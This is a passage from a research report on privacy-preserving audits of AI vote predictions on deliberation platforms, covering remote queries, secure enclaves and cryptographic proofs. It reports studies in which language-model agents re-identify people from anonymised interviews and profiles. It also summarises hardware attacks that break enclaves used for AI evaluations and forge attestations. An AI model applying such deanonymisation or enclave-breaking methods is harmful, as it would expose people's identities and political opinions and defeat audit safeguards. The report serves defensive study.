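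People can agree to have an interview published without agreeing to be identified. Li notes that the script for the general workforce interviews, a separate part of the dataset, included the line "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you", which a participant could reasonably take as a promise of anonymity. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own technical skills. A deliberation platform would have to explain the risk of identification as clearly as its plan to publish, especially since many countries' laws give political opinions special protection.

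In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on thousands of online profiles. They report recall, the share of people whom the method correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its identifications that are correct. A searcher can raise precision by guessing only when the evidence is strong, but this lowers recall.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
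|---|---|---|
| Find the real identities of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News by searching the web | 90% | 67% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News | 99% | 45.1% |
| Match two sets of film reviews by the same person, among 9,781 Reddit users | 90% | 8.5% |

On the LinkedIn test, an adapted version of the Netflix method had a recall of only 0.1 percent. That method needs structured data, such as a table of ratings, and extracting comparable clues from ordinary writing used to require a skilled investigator. Language models can now do most of that work. The need for this work never protected a vote matrix, because it is already a table.

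The first two results probably overstate the risk to an average person. The researchers needed to know who the users really were, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They then removed names and other direct identifiers from the data. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles may also reveal more about themselves elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues also ran their web search on 33 of the scientists from the Anthropic dataset and judged that it had correctly identified nine and misidentified two.

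The film test is the closest to a deliberation platform, because each profile contained only opinions about films. Recall was low overall, but it rose from 3.1 percent for people whose two profiles shared one film to 48.1 percent for those whose profiles shared ten or more. Someone who votes in one consultation and comments publicly on the same issues elsewhere creates a similar overlap.

Li's 25 percent success rate applies to scientists who had discussed published work, and the rate for people in general is much lower. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a search on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. They found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent, with a higher rate among scientists. These matches are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names.

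To measure success against known identities, Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of them. Across all the models, the average rate of confident, correct identification was 51 percent for professors but only 6 percent for actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are easy to find online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. In a local consultation, a councillor or well-known campaigner is probably more like the professors in this respect, and a resident with little online presence is much harder for a stranger to find.

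Deleting names from the text helps only a little. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 of the Anthropic interviews that they had linked to a person or a small group of people. After standard software had removed names and similar identifiers, three language models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53. Finding and rewriting revealing details in each interview reduced this to between zero and seven, while keeping about three quarters of the information that the team wanted to preserve for researchers. But if the platform's model made its predictions from the original text, an auditor can't reproduce them from the rewritten version.

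Polis limits statements to 140 characters, so a statement offers far fewer clues than an interview, and only about 16 percent of participants in Gelauff's data wrote one. But the author number in the export connects each statement to its author's votes. If someone writes that lorries block the door of their bakery on Main Street, neighbours can identify the baker and then look up how they voted on everything else. Remesh participants write longer answers, so a similar file from Remesh would probably reveal more.

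The operator can break this connection by leaving out the author numbers. It would also have to delete the automatic "agree" votes, because their timestamps could reveal the authors. An auditor would lose little, since these votes aren't real answers, but outsiders could no longer repeat Gelauff's check on authors' views.

### Why published ballots reveal so little

Research on elections is far more reassuring. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse studied what would happen if Maricopa County, Arizona, published a record of every ballot from the 2020 general election. Each record shows the voter's precinct, voting method and ballot style, meaning the set of contests they could vote in. Voter files list the same facts next to people's names. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose the same presidential candidate, anyone could look up the ten names and know how each person voted for president.

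Such cases were rare. Publishing every ballot would have revealed at least one vote for 3,492 people, or 0.17 percent of the 2,089,563 voters. The county's existing reports, which give totals by precinct and voting method, already revealed a vote for 0.05 percent, so the full records would have exposed about 2,400 more people.

The ballots had about 60 contests, nearly twice the number of statements a typical Polis participant votes on. They were still safer than Polis records because voters with the same ballot style all receive the same contests, so the records lack the distinctive gaps of a Polis row. They also contain no written opinions that could identify their author.

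Kuriwaki and colleagues also examined a narrower risk than the Netflix study did. They counted a vote as revealed only if it could be worked out from precinct, method and ballot style. They did not consider a searcher who already knows some of a person's choices, and they set aside the risk from timestamps. The average combination of precinct, method and style covers about 475 voters, not many more people than in a typical Polis conversation. Someone who knew a dozen of a neighbour's choices might therefore be able to find the neighbour's ballot, although party-line voting would make many ballots look alike. The 99.83 percent is a good estimate of the risk from those three facts, but a deliberation platform can't assume that its participants would be equally safe.

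A short ballot would also protect against this kind of searcher. Three questions with the options yes, no and abstain allow only 27 different ballots, so an average of about 12 out of 332 voters would cast each one. With 128 statements, so many rows are possible that two participants with long voting records would almost never have the same one.

Some voting systems partly protect voters from being identified by not recording which pages of a multi-page ballot belong together. Similarly, a platform could split each participant's votes into small batches of statements and publish them without showing which batches came from the same person. Outsiders could still check approval rates among the votes cast, but they could not retrain a model that predicts each vote from the participant's other votes, so they would lose the main test of preference inference.

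### Small groups carry most of the risk

Of the 3,492 exposed voters in Maricopa County, 86 percent had cast one of two rare kinds of ballot, which together made up 0.6 percent of the total. One was the provisional ballot, which officials may offer when a voter's name is missing from the precinct's list. The other covered only federal offices and was for voters who had not shown the proof of citizenship that Arizona requires for state elections. Publishing the ballot records would have revealed at least one vote cast by 22.6 percent of the people who used these ballots, compared with 0.02 percent of everyone else.

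Small groups are vulnerable because they are more likely to be unanimous. Suppose each voter has a 70 percent chance of supporting one candidate and a 30 percent chance of supporting the other. The chance that all *n* voters in a group agree is 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.3<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 17 percent for a group of five and 0.04 percent for a group of 22. When a group is unanimous, a searcher can learn a member's vote from any row, or from a table of totals, because everyone voted the same way.

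A participant's row is also easier to find if they belong to a small group. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity*, organisers who already know their participants can link Polis votes to their own records of age and gender. If a public file included such details, someone looking for a participant could search only that person's group. Under the earlier assumptions, an average of 0.6 other participants would match three known votes in a conversation of 332, but only 0.1 would in a subgroup of 60. In a group of five, an average of 0.5 others would match a single known vote.

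Exposure may do more harm to people with unpopular opinions, even when they are no more likely to be exposed. In Maricopa County, the records would have revealed the votes of 0.10 percent of Libertarian voters, 0.19 percent of Biden voters and 0.14 percent of Trump voters. But the exposed Libertarians had few neighbours who agreed with them, while the exposed Biden and Trump voters were mostly in their area's majority.

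Election officials often deal with this by hiding or merging results for small groups. Kuriwaki and colleagues calculated that doing so for every group of five or fewer ballots would prevent 65 percent of the exposures in Maricopa County. Preventing all of them would require a threshold of 31, which would also affect more than 11,000 voters whose choices were never at risk. The county could still publish complete totals, so the election result would not change. An auditor looking for subgroup error would lose much more information, because a threshold of 31 would hide every smaller group.

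Removing unnecessary labels can make people harder to identify with little loss of useful information. For example, once election officials have counted a provisional ballot, they have little reason to keep labeling it as provisional and could list it with the other ballots cast in person. A deliberation platform can also leave details that auditors don't need out of its public file. But auditors need age and opinion cluster to measure subgroup error, so if the platform leaves these out of the public file, it has to give auditors another way to use them.

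## Can an auditor get answers by remote query without seeing the responses?

An operator that leaves ages and opinion clusters out of its public file can still let an auditor use them through a remote query. The auditor sends a program to the server that holds the records, and the server runs it and returns only the result. This works well for questions the auditor can write down in advance, but less well when the auditor doesn't yet know what is wrong with the data. In the best-documented trials, the companies under study could also refuse any question.

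### From a question to a table of counts

The software in those trials was PySyft, a free program from the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion used it. Dailymotion loaded its records onto a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data, which are stand-in records with the same structure as the real ones. The researchers wrote and tested their program on the mock data, then submitted it with an explanation of what they wanted to find out and how. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the program run on the real records, and the researchers received the answer.

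On a deliberation platform, the operator would load the predictions, the held-out votes and the participants' age groups. A program to measure subgroup error could look like this:

```
match each prediction to the held-out vote by the same
    participant on the same statement
drop the automatic "agree" votes of statement authors
attach each participant's age group

for each age group:
    if it has fewer than 20 participants, return "too few"
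    otherwise return the number of participants,
        the number of passes, and four counts:
            predicted agree,    voted agree
            predicted agree,    voted disagree
            predicted disagree, voted agree
            predicted disagree, voted disagree
```

In the earlier example about banning cars from Main Street, the four counts for participants aged 65 and over would be 6, 8, 2 and 4. The auditor can use these to calculate the error rate, the balanced accuracy and the change in the group's approval of the ban. If the program returned only an error rate, the auditor would need a new request for each of the other measures. Imana (2023) proposes a similar division of work for audits of job advertising on social media. The platform sorts its relevance scores into a histogram for each demographic group, adds noise and returns the histograms. The auditor then applies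 the fairness measure of its choice.

If the operator adds no noise, a remote query on a question the auditor has foreseen gives the same counts as full access would.

The arrangement provides input privacy against the auditor, but the operator's staff can still see every vote. It doesn't guarantee output privacy, because a reader can sometimes recover one person's answer by subtracting one approved total from another. The operator also learns what the auditor is looking for. If a program singles out older participants, for example, the operator's reviewers can see which predictions to improve. The operator should therefore publish a commitment to its predictions before it reads the program.

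### What the researchers found at Dailymotion and LinkedIn

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used remote queries to check predicted votes or survey answers. The closest evidence comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses what a website's users see next.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in which four researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The Christchurch Call organised the pilots. It is a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

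| | Dailymotion | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 10 million video recommendations | About 70 million feed rankings |
| Control on queries | Staff approved each query by hand | Software enforced a privacy budget for each request |
| Main question | Do the algorithms amplify suggestive videos? | Do the algorithms favour some industries? |
| Reported result | No disproportionate amplification of highly suggestive videos | Technology, finance and law over-represented two to three times |

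The Dailymotion result in the table comes from Beers and Toner. Wagh and colleagues report a different aspect of it. Dailymotion's main algorithm, which handled 77 percent of the traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness, while two others recommended only videos in the lower half of the range. Both accounts can be right, since an algorithm can recommend suggestive videos without favouring them. Wagh and colleagues think Dailymotion may have deliberately kept such videos out of the two smaller algorithms to protect advertisers or comply with regulations, but an auditor can't confirm that from a log of recommendations.

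The audit used Dailymotion's own suggestiveness score, which combined signals for violence and sexual content, so any error in the score would have carried over into the results. An auditor who compares opinion clusters on a deliberation platform also depends on the operator's calculations.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence about an algorithm. The researchers compared each industry's share of posts with its share of US employment, and the gap may reflect who uses LinkedIn. According to OpenDP, the open-source project whose software added the noise, each row held the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session. Without the lower-ranked posts, nobody could check whether the algorithm had favoured some industries. A deliberation platform could create the same problem by loading its completed approval rates without the held-out votes.

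The researchers also compared two versions of LinkedIn's ranking system using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single item gets all of it. The AI-based version scored 0.31 and the traditional one 0.28, each with a margin of 0.02, so the difference could be noise. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether an operator's new prediction model treats groups differently from the old one.

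The accounts differ on how Dailymotion protected its users. According to *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, PySyft made every result differentially private at both companies. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion relied on manual approval instead, although they also mention a differentially private calculation on its data. If Dailymotion released some results without noise, users' privacy depended on whether its reviewers could recognise a revealing statistic.

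LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget there, but neither Wagh and colleagues nor OpenDP gives its size, so readers can't judge how strong the protection was or how much it reduced accuracy. The accounts are also vague about time. The Christchurch Call announced the initiative in September 2022 and completed its first phase in November 2023, but those fourteen months included building the software. Beers and Toner report that, because the researchers never saw Dailymotion's data, neither side needed an extensive legal review.

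Most of the favourable evidence comes from people close to the software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* names the four people who wrote the technical report on the pilots, and the paper by Wagh and colleagues identifies all four as OpenMined researchers. The pilots show that outsiders can run useful calculations on tens of millions of private records. They provide less evidence that the method can expose a fault a company would rather hide, since neither company received an especially damaging result.

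### Health records and a public log

OpenSAFELY, a system for research on English health records, has been used much more heavily. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *OpenSAFELY*. It runs inside the data centres of the two companies that supply most family doctors' record software. Together the two companies hold the records of more than 99 percent of England's population. A researcher writes a program using dummy data, which the system generates without reference to real patients. The program then runs on the real records, and the researcher sees only summary tables and graphs. Before any of these leaves the system, staff check it by hand for details that could identify a patient.

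By January 2024, researchers from 11 organisations had produced 59 published papers this way. *Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*, a 2026 study, used the same method, and its authors had access only to aggregated data. However, developers who hold contracts with the English health service can open the tables of individual records, which contain no names but which the study describes as potentially re-identifiable. A deliberation platform would also need a few people with this kind of access to maintain the system and investigate faults.

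OpenSAFELY keeps a public log of all code that anyone has run on the real records. Researchers may keep their code private while working, but they must publish it with their results or within 12 months of first running it, whichever comes first. All 59 papers shared their code, compared with fewer than one in 200 papers in medical research generally.

Such a log would help when an auditor searches for groups that nobody named in advance. If the auditor tests 200 subgroups and reports only the worst, readers can find all 200 tests in the log and apply the stricter threshold themselves. The delay before publication would also prevent the operator's engineers from learning from the log which groups the auditor was examining. However, this would work only if somebody other than the operator reviewed the code.

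Published code also lets someone else repeat an audit. OpenMined contrasts remote queries with data clean rooms, where researchers get access for a fixed period and then lose the data and code. In OpenSAFELY, an exact repeat is difficult because one of the two suppliers rebuilds its database every week. A closed consultation no longer changes, so the same program should return the same counts a year later if the operator has kept the records and the predictions.

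The comparison with health records has limits. Researchers on OpenSAFELY mostly study diseases and treatments, and their findings rarely threaten the companies that store the records, whereas an auditor's findings could embarrass the operator that runs the server. OpenSAFELY also leaves out doctors' free-text notes, but some deliberation platforms make predictions from what participants write. A program can process written answers without showing them to the auditor, but then the auditor can't read an answer to find out why it led to a wrong prediction.

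### Oddities that mock data hide

Wagh and colleagues found that they could not have written working queries without LinkedIn's mock data, but that the mock data were sometimes misleading. They followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails with many extreme values. Programs that had worked in testing ran into unforeseen problems on the real records, and the team had to send further queries to learn what the real data looked like.

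Deliberation data also have long tails, in which a few participants vote far more than the rest. In the Make.org consultation on the future of Europe, the average participant cast about 16 votes, although there were thousands of proposals. Suppose that in a subgroup of 60 people, 59 cast 16 votes each and one cast 2,000. That one person would supply more than two thirds of the group's votes, so an error rate calculated from all the votes would mostly reflect how well that person's votes were predicted. If everyone in the mock data cast between 10 and 30 votes, the auditor would have no reason to suspect this. The program should therefore calculate an error rate for each participant before averaging, or use only one vote per person.

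Other oddities are specific to a platform. An auditor who mixed up Polis's two codes for "agree" would notice, because an error rate of 20 percent would appear as 80 percent. The automatic "agree" votes recorded for statement authors are harder to spot because they would not make the error count look unusual. Gelauff could study them because the exports contain individual votes, but an auditor who relies on remote queries has to know about them already or think to ask.

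More realistic mock data would help, but they can put privacy at risk. OpenSAFELY avoids this risk by generating its dummy data independently of real patients. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the dummy data don't reproduce the relationships between variables, and researchers can't use them to find out in advance whether a study is feasible. Wagh and colleagues suggest that an organisation could include a few real records, synthetic data or an old snapshot. On a deliberation platform, even a few real records would expose some participants' opinions.

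For Polis, it is better to rehearse on one of the hundreds of real conversations that organisers have already published, with its gaps, outliers and automatic votes. These files don't include age groups or a separate model's predictions, so the operator would have to add invented ones. The auditor should begin the real audit with simple checks, such as how often each vote code occurs, how many votes the most active participants cast, and how many ages are missing.

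Each check takes time if a person has to approve it. The UK catalogue entry *OpenMined* lists companies' ability to review code at their own pace as a benefit, but an auditor may see it as a drawback. If an audit takes 30 rounds of queries and each review takes two working days, the reviews alone last 12 weeks, and the town may have adopted its traffic plan by then. Nab and colleagues also note that writing code and solving problems can be slower without direct sight of the data.

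An auditor can avoid many rounds by putting the whole search in one program, which needs only a single review. The program could test every combination of age, sex and district and return the five with the highest error rates. It would find the worst group among those the auditor had defined, but it would not reveal, for example, that half the people in that group had copied their answers from the same campaign leaflet, unless the auditor had included a test for that.

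### When the operator refuses a question

In the deployments that Beers and Toner reviewed, the owner of the data or model could approve or deny every question. Some review is necessary, because a badly written or malicious program could copy the records it was supposed to summarise. But an operator that reviews the code for leaks can also reject a question because it fears the answer, and give privacy as the reason. Neither Beers and Toner nor Wagh and colleagues report how many proposals Dailymotion or LinkedIn turned down, so readers can't tell whether the companies let the researchers ask the most awkward questions.

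An operator can also obstruct an audit without refusing any request. It can leave age out of the data it loads, take a month to complete each review, or set a privacy budget so small that noise obscures the results for a group of 60.

One remedy is to have someone other than the operator, such as a custodian, review each program. The reviewer may reject a program only for exposing participants, not for its subject, and needs enough technical skill to recognise a leak. The operator should be able to point out risks that an outsider might miss, but should not make the final decision.

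If the operator keeps its veto, publishing each refusal discourages its use. The auditor could post a dated description of every question it submits, along with the operator's decision and reasons. If an operator approves 19 questions and refuses the one about older participants, readers can judge that refusal for themselves. OpenSAFELY's log would not show the refusal, because it records only code that has run. An audit log has to record each question when the auditor submits it, and the auditor or custodian should keep the log.

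*The Accountability Paradox* (2025) proposes removing the reviewer. A platform would offer an interface that accepts only questions about totals, adds noise to every answer, and stops answering once a researcher has used up a privacy budget. The paper estimates that a major platform could build one in six to twelve months, and suggests that regulators require it of very large platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Staff could no longer reject individual questions, but someone would still have to set the budget and choose which records to load. An interface limited to standard totals might also be unable to run a search across hundreds of subgroups.

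All of these remedies work only if the operator agrees to take part. *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022), a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, noted that the initiative had started without the biggest social media companies. Twitter was one of its founding partners, but the UK catalogue entry lists deployments only at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Companies that volunteer for an audit may also have less to hide than those that don't.

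Beers and Toner therefore recommend a legal duty to answer as a backstop. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide data for projects that the National Science Foundation has vetted. But legal powers don't guarantee audits. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Australia's competition regulator and the Netherlands Court of Audit can already examine certain algorithms but have seldom done so.

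Laws written for large social media companies would not cover most deliberation platforms. The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly 800 times the number of participants in the Make.org consultation on Europe. A government that commissions a consultation can instead use its contract to require the operator to answer auditors' queries. The contract can list the records that the operator must load, set a deadline for each answer and name the person who settles disputes. A city that runs its own copy of Polis has no outside operator, so the city council would have to impose the duty on its own staff.

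## What do secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs add?

When an auditor queries a model remotely, the operator can see what is being tested, and the operator's staff could run a different program and return invented counts. If the auditor instead ran the model on its own computer, it would see the participants' responses, and the model's owner would have to hand over a trade secret. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, designed so that the machine's owner can't read its contents. Both sides can therefore put their secrets into it without showing them to each other. Cryptographic methods can provide some of the same protections without special hardware, but they are harder to apply to large models.

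### An audit inside an enclave

Suppose a town's consultation used a prediction model that the operator licensed from another company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for testing language models that would work like this for predicted votes:

1. The auditor, the operator and the model's owner read the program that will make the comparison and agree to it. Each calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
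2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented server and loads the program. The chip takes fingerprints of all the software in the enclave and signs them with a key that depends on secret numbers inside the chip. This signed statement is the attestation. Each party checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with the ones it expected, and looks for a random number it has just sent, which shows that the statement is new.
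3. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and everyone uses this key to encrypt what they send. The operator sends the responses and age groups, the owner sends the model, and the auditor sends a list of the votes to hold out and the groups to examine.
4. The program retrains the model without the held-out votes, predicts them and counts the mistakes. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted throughout.
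5. The enclave releases the counts for each group of at least 20 participants, shuts down and destroys its keys.

The auditor sends the list as encrypted data, separately from the program, so the operator can review every line that will run without learning which groups the auditor suspects. The program has to enforce the minimum group size, because the operator can't check whether the list contains a group of one person.

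When the code itself is secret, Trask and colleagues let a party redact parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The audit is simpler if the operator has already published a commitment to its predictions and participants have answered new questions. The operator then doesn't have to supply the model, and the program only has to compare the predictions with the answers.

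### Who the parties still have to trust

The chip's manufacturer certifies the keys that sign attestations, so anyone who obtained the manufacturer's own keys could certify a fake one. The manufacturer also writes the lowest layers of the chip's software, which outsiders can't inspect. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a manufacturer could not easily use them to target one audit.

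An attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't guarantee that the program is safe or correct. If reviewers miss a line that copies responses into the results, the chip will still sign the attestation. Reviewers also have to consider the operating system and software libraries, since a flaw in any of them could expose the data. With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces an identical file, so anyone can confirm that a fingerprint belongs to the published code. If someone swaps in a different program, one honest person who reports a mismatched fingerprint is enough to expose it.

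The auditor must also trust whoever supplies the data. If the operator uploads made-up votes, the enclave will correctly calculate the error rate for those votes, but not for participants' real ones. A cryptographic commitment that the operator publishes during the consultation can link the uploaded votes to the ones participants entered.

Whoever rents the server can switch it off. If the operator rents it and expects a bad result, it could stop the run and blame a technical fault, so it is safer if the auditor or a custodian rents the server.

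### From five biology questions to a commercial model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this kind of joint evaluation by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the institute supplied five rows from a set of biology questions. Both were public stand-ins for the secret models and tests the two organisations would want to protect in a real evaluation. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using mock versions of the model and questions, staff on both sides read and approved it, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and returned the result to the researcher.

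Beers and Toner report that the run took under two hours. The team itself reports that writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that, so most of the time went to agreeing on the program. Five questions can't reveal much about a model, and no real secrets were at stake, so the trial is mainly evidence that two organisations can agree on a program and run it this way. A short program that counts wrong predictions should not take much longer to review, although lawyers and data protection officers may need more time when the responses are real.

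Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured speed, cost and accuracy with a larger model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave that could use only ordinary processors. To fit the model into memory, they reduced the precision of its parameters to four bits each. The table compares the enclave with two unprotected machines. Speed and cost are per token (a word or fragment of a word), and accuracy is on a general-knowledge test.

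| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the table, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the remaining difference comes from working without a GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.

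If a language model had to process 500 tokens for each of 3,000 held-out responses, the audit would take more than nine days in this enclave and cost about $87. On the GPU, it would take two hours and cost less than $2. Nine days is slow but acceptable for a single audit, though it would be a serious problem for an auditor who wanted to test several versions of a model before a council vote. The latent factor models on some platforms need far less computation, so the choice of machine hardly matters for them.

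Newer enclaves include a GPU. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a 2026 paper, ran three models with seven to nine billion parameters on texts from several parties, using a single Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. It used Qwen3-8B, the language model from the benchmark of fourteen consultations, to supervise them. Models of the size researchers have tested on deliberation data therefore fit comfortably in such an enclave.

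In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced an evaluation in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial system whose parameters Google doesn't publish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it on dangerous requests from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. *Double Blind Evals*, most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, gives the computing overhead as under 5 percent, but the figure comes from Nvidia's earlier description of the chip. The paper doesn't report how the model scored.

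The arrangement still required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. An auditor of a deliberation platform could ask to check more of the software, since Polis is already open source and most models that predict votes are much simpler than Gemini.

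AVERI's staff also received the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave. That is reasonable for answers to test prompts, but predicted votes are guesses about the politics of named or identifiable people, so a deliberation audit should do all the scoring inside the enclave.

When a platform uses a language model, the wording of the prompt can affect the predictions as much as the choice of model, and an attestation can cover the prompt too. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a 2026 proposal for public funding bodies, Microsoft's confidential service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Schnabl and colleagues also attach the audited model's fingerprint to every answer the model later gives. A platform could print the same fingerprint in its consultation report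 so that readers could check that the model that passed the audit filled in the missing votes.

### When the operator owns the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the main commercial enclaves. The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its inventors work. The first two attacks concerned an older generation of Intel's server chips, whereas TEE.fail also worked on newer ones, according to the company's *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the TEE.fail device from second-hand parts for under $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

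Besides exposing data, the TEE.fail team extracted a secret attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false attestations for unprotected software. The Hacker News (2025) reports that stolen keys also undermine the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs, the hardware used in the 2024 and 2026 evaluations.

Neither chip maker promised a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its product, and Intel takes the same position. This describes their products fairly, since server enclaves are meant for data centres with guards and locked doors. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server. An auditor who accepts an enclave in the operator's own server room is in the same position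 as these customers.

The gain from breaking an enclave depends on who owns the machine. An operator already has the responses, but by breaking its own enclave it could read the auditor's list of tests or forge a result. If the auditor owned the machine, it could take the responses and the model. A town council has little reason to tamper with a server to hide a few points of error, but a contractor might have one if its next government contract depends on the result.

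Later attacks have made the problem worse. DDRop needs only brief physical access to the machine and a device that costs under $200, and it can both read and alter protected data on an up-to-date Intel system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack that lets whoever controls an AMD server's basic software read protected memory and falsify the attestation. AMD has released firmware against Mior and planned to send server makers a further update in December 2026. Auditors can refuse to use a server with outdated firmware, but they have no such remedy for physical attacks like DDRop.

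The safest place for an audit is therefore a large commercial data centre that neither the operator nor the auditor controls. The auditor also needs to confirm that the enclave is running there. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a widely used way of connecting to enclaves checks the software but not the server's location, so an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine without being noticed. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Some services have begun to check the location or to accept only specific chips that they know are in a secure building.

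Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers would also help the auditor, because a cheater would have to forge both attestations. But Schnabl and colleagues note that the data would then be in two places, and a breach of either would expose them. That added risk may be too great for political opinions, which nobody can take back after a leak.

### Comparing votes without bringing them together

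Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. They could do this in an enclave, or on ordinary computers by exchanging numbers masked with random ones.

This suits an audit in which participants' answers to new questions go straight to a custodian. The operator has the predictions and the custodian has the votes, and neither needs to see the other's data. If +1 means agree and −1 means disagree, multiplying a prediction *p* by the real vote *v* gives +1 when the prediction is right and −1 when it is wrong. The two parties therefore need the sum of these products.

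Suppose the model predicted "agree" (*p* = +1) and the participant disagreed (*v* = −1). A helper, who sees neither *p* nor *v*, gives the operator a random number *a* = 4 and the custodian a random number *b* = 7. The helper also splits the product *ab* = 28 into two random parts and gives 10 to the operator and 18 to the custodian.

| | Operator | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Sends to the other | *p* + *a* = 5 | *v* + *b* = 6 |
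| Calculates | 10 − 4 × 6 = −14 | 18 + 5 × (−1) = 13 |

The two results add up to −1, so the prediction was wrong. This always works because

(*p* + *a*)*v* − *a*(*v* + *b*) + *ab* = *pv*

Each party adds up its own results for the whole subgroup, and the parties then combine only these two sums. Combining their results for a single participant would reveal that person's vote. In the earlier subgroup of 60, the two sums would add up to 18, which means 39 correct predictions and 21 errors. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so masked numbers such as 5 and 6 reveal nothing about the original values.

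This method is vulnerable to collusion. If the helper tells the operator that *b* was 7, the operator can subtract it from 6 and learn the vote. The parties could replace the helper with further cryptography between themselves, but this would take more computation. They also have to follow the rules, because entering false numbers makes the total wrong.

Three thousand multiplications are very little work for a computer. A language model with eight billion parameters needs billions of them for every token, and doing each one on masked numbers would be far slower than normal. It therefore makes sense to run the model normally and use multi-party computation only to compare its predictions with the votes.

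### Proving an error rate without showing the votes

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose the operator says that its model made 21 errors in the subgroup of 60. It publishes a separate commitment to each prediction and each vote, which works like a sealed envelope. It then copies the 60 pairs of predictions and votes, shuffles the copy, and reverses both answers in a random selection of pairs, so that "agree, disagree" becomes "disagree, agree", before sealing the copy too. Reversing both answers doesn't change whether a prediction is correct.

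The auditor now tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the operator reveals how it shuffled and reversed the pairs. With a suitable type of commitment, the auditor can check this against the envelopes without opening them. If it lands tails, the operator opens the copy and the auditor counts 21 mismatches, but can't tell whose they are or how anybody voted. An operator that lies about the number will fail at least one of these checks, so each round catches it at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh copy, a lie has about one chance in a million of going undetected.

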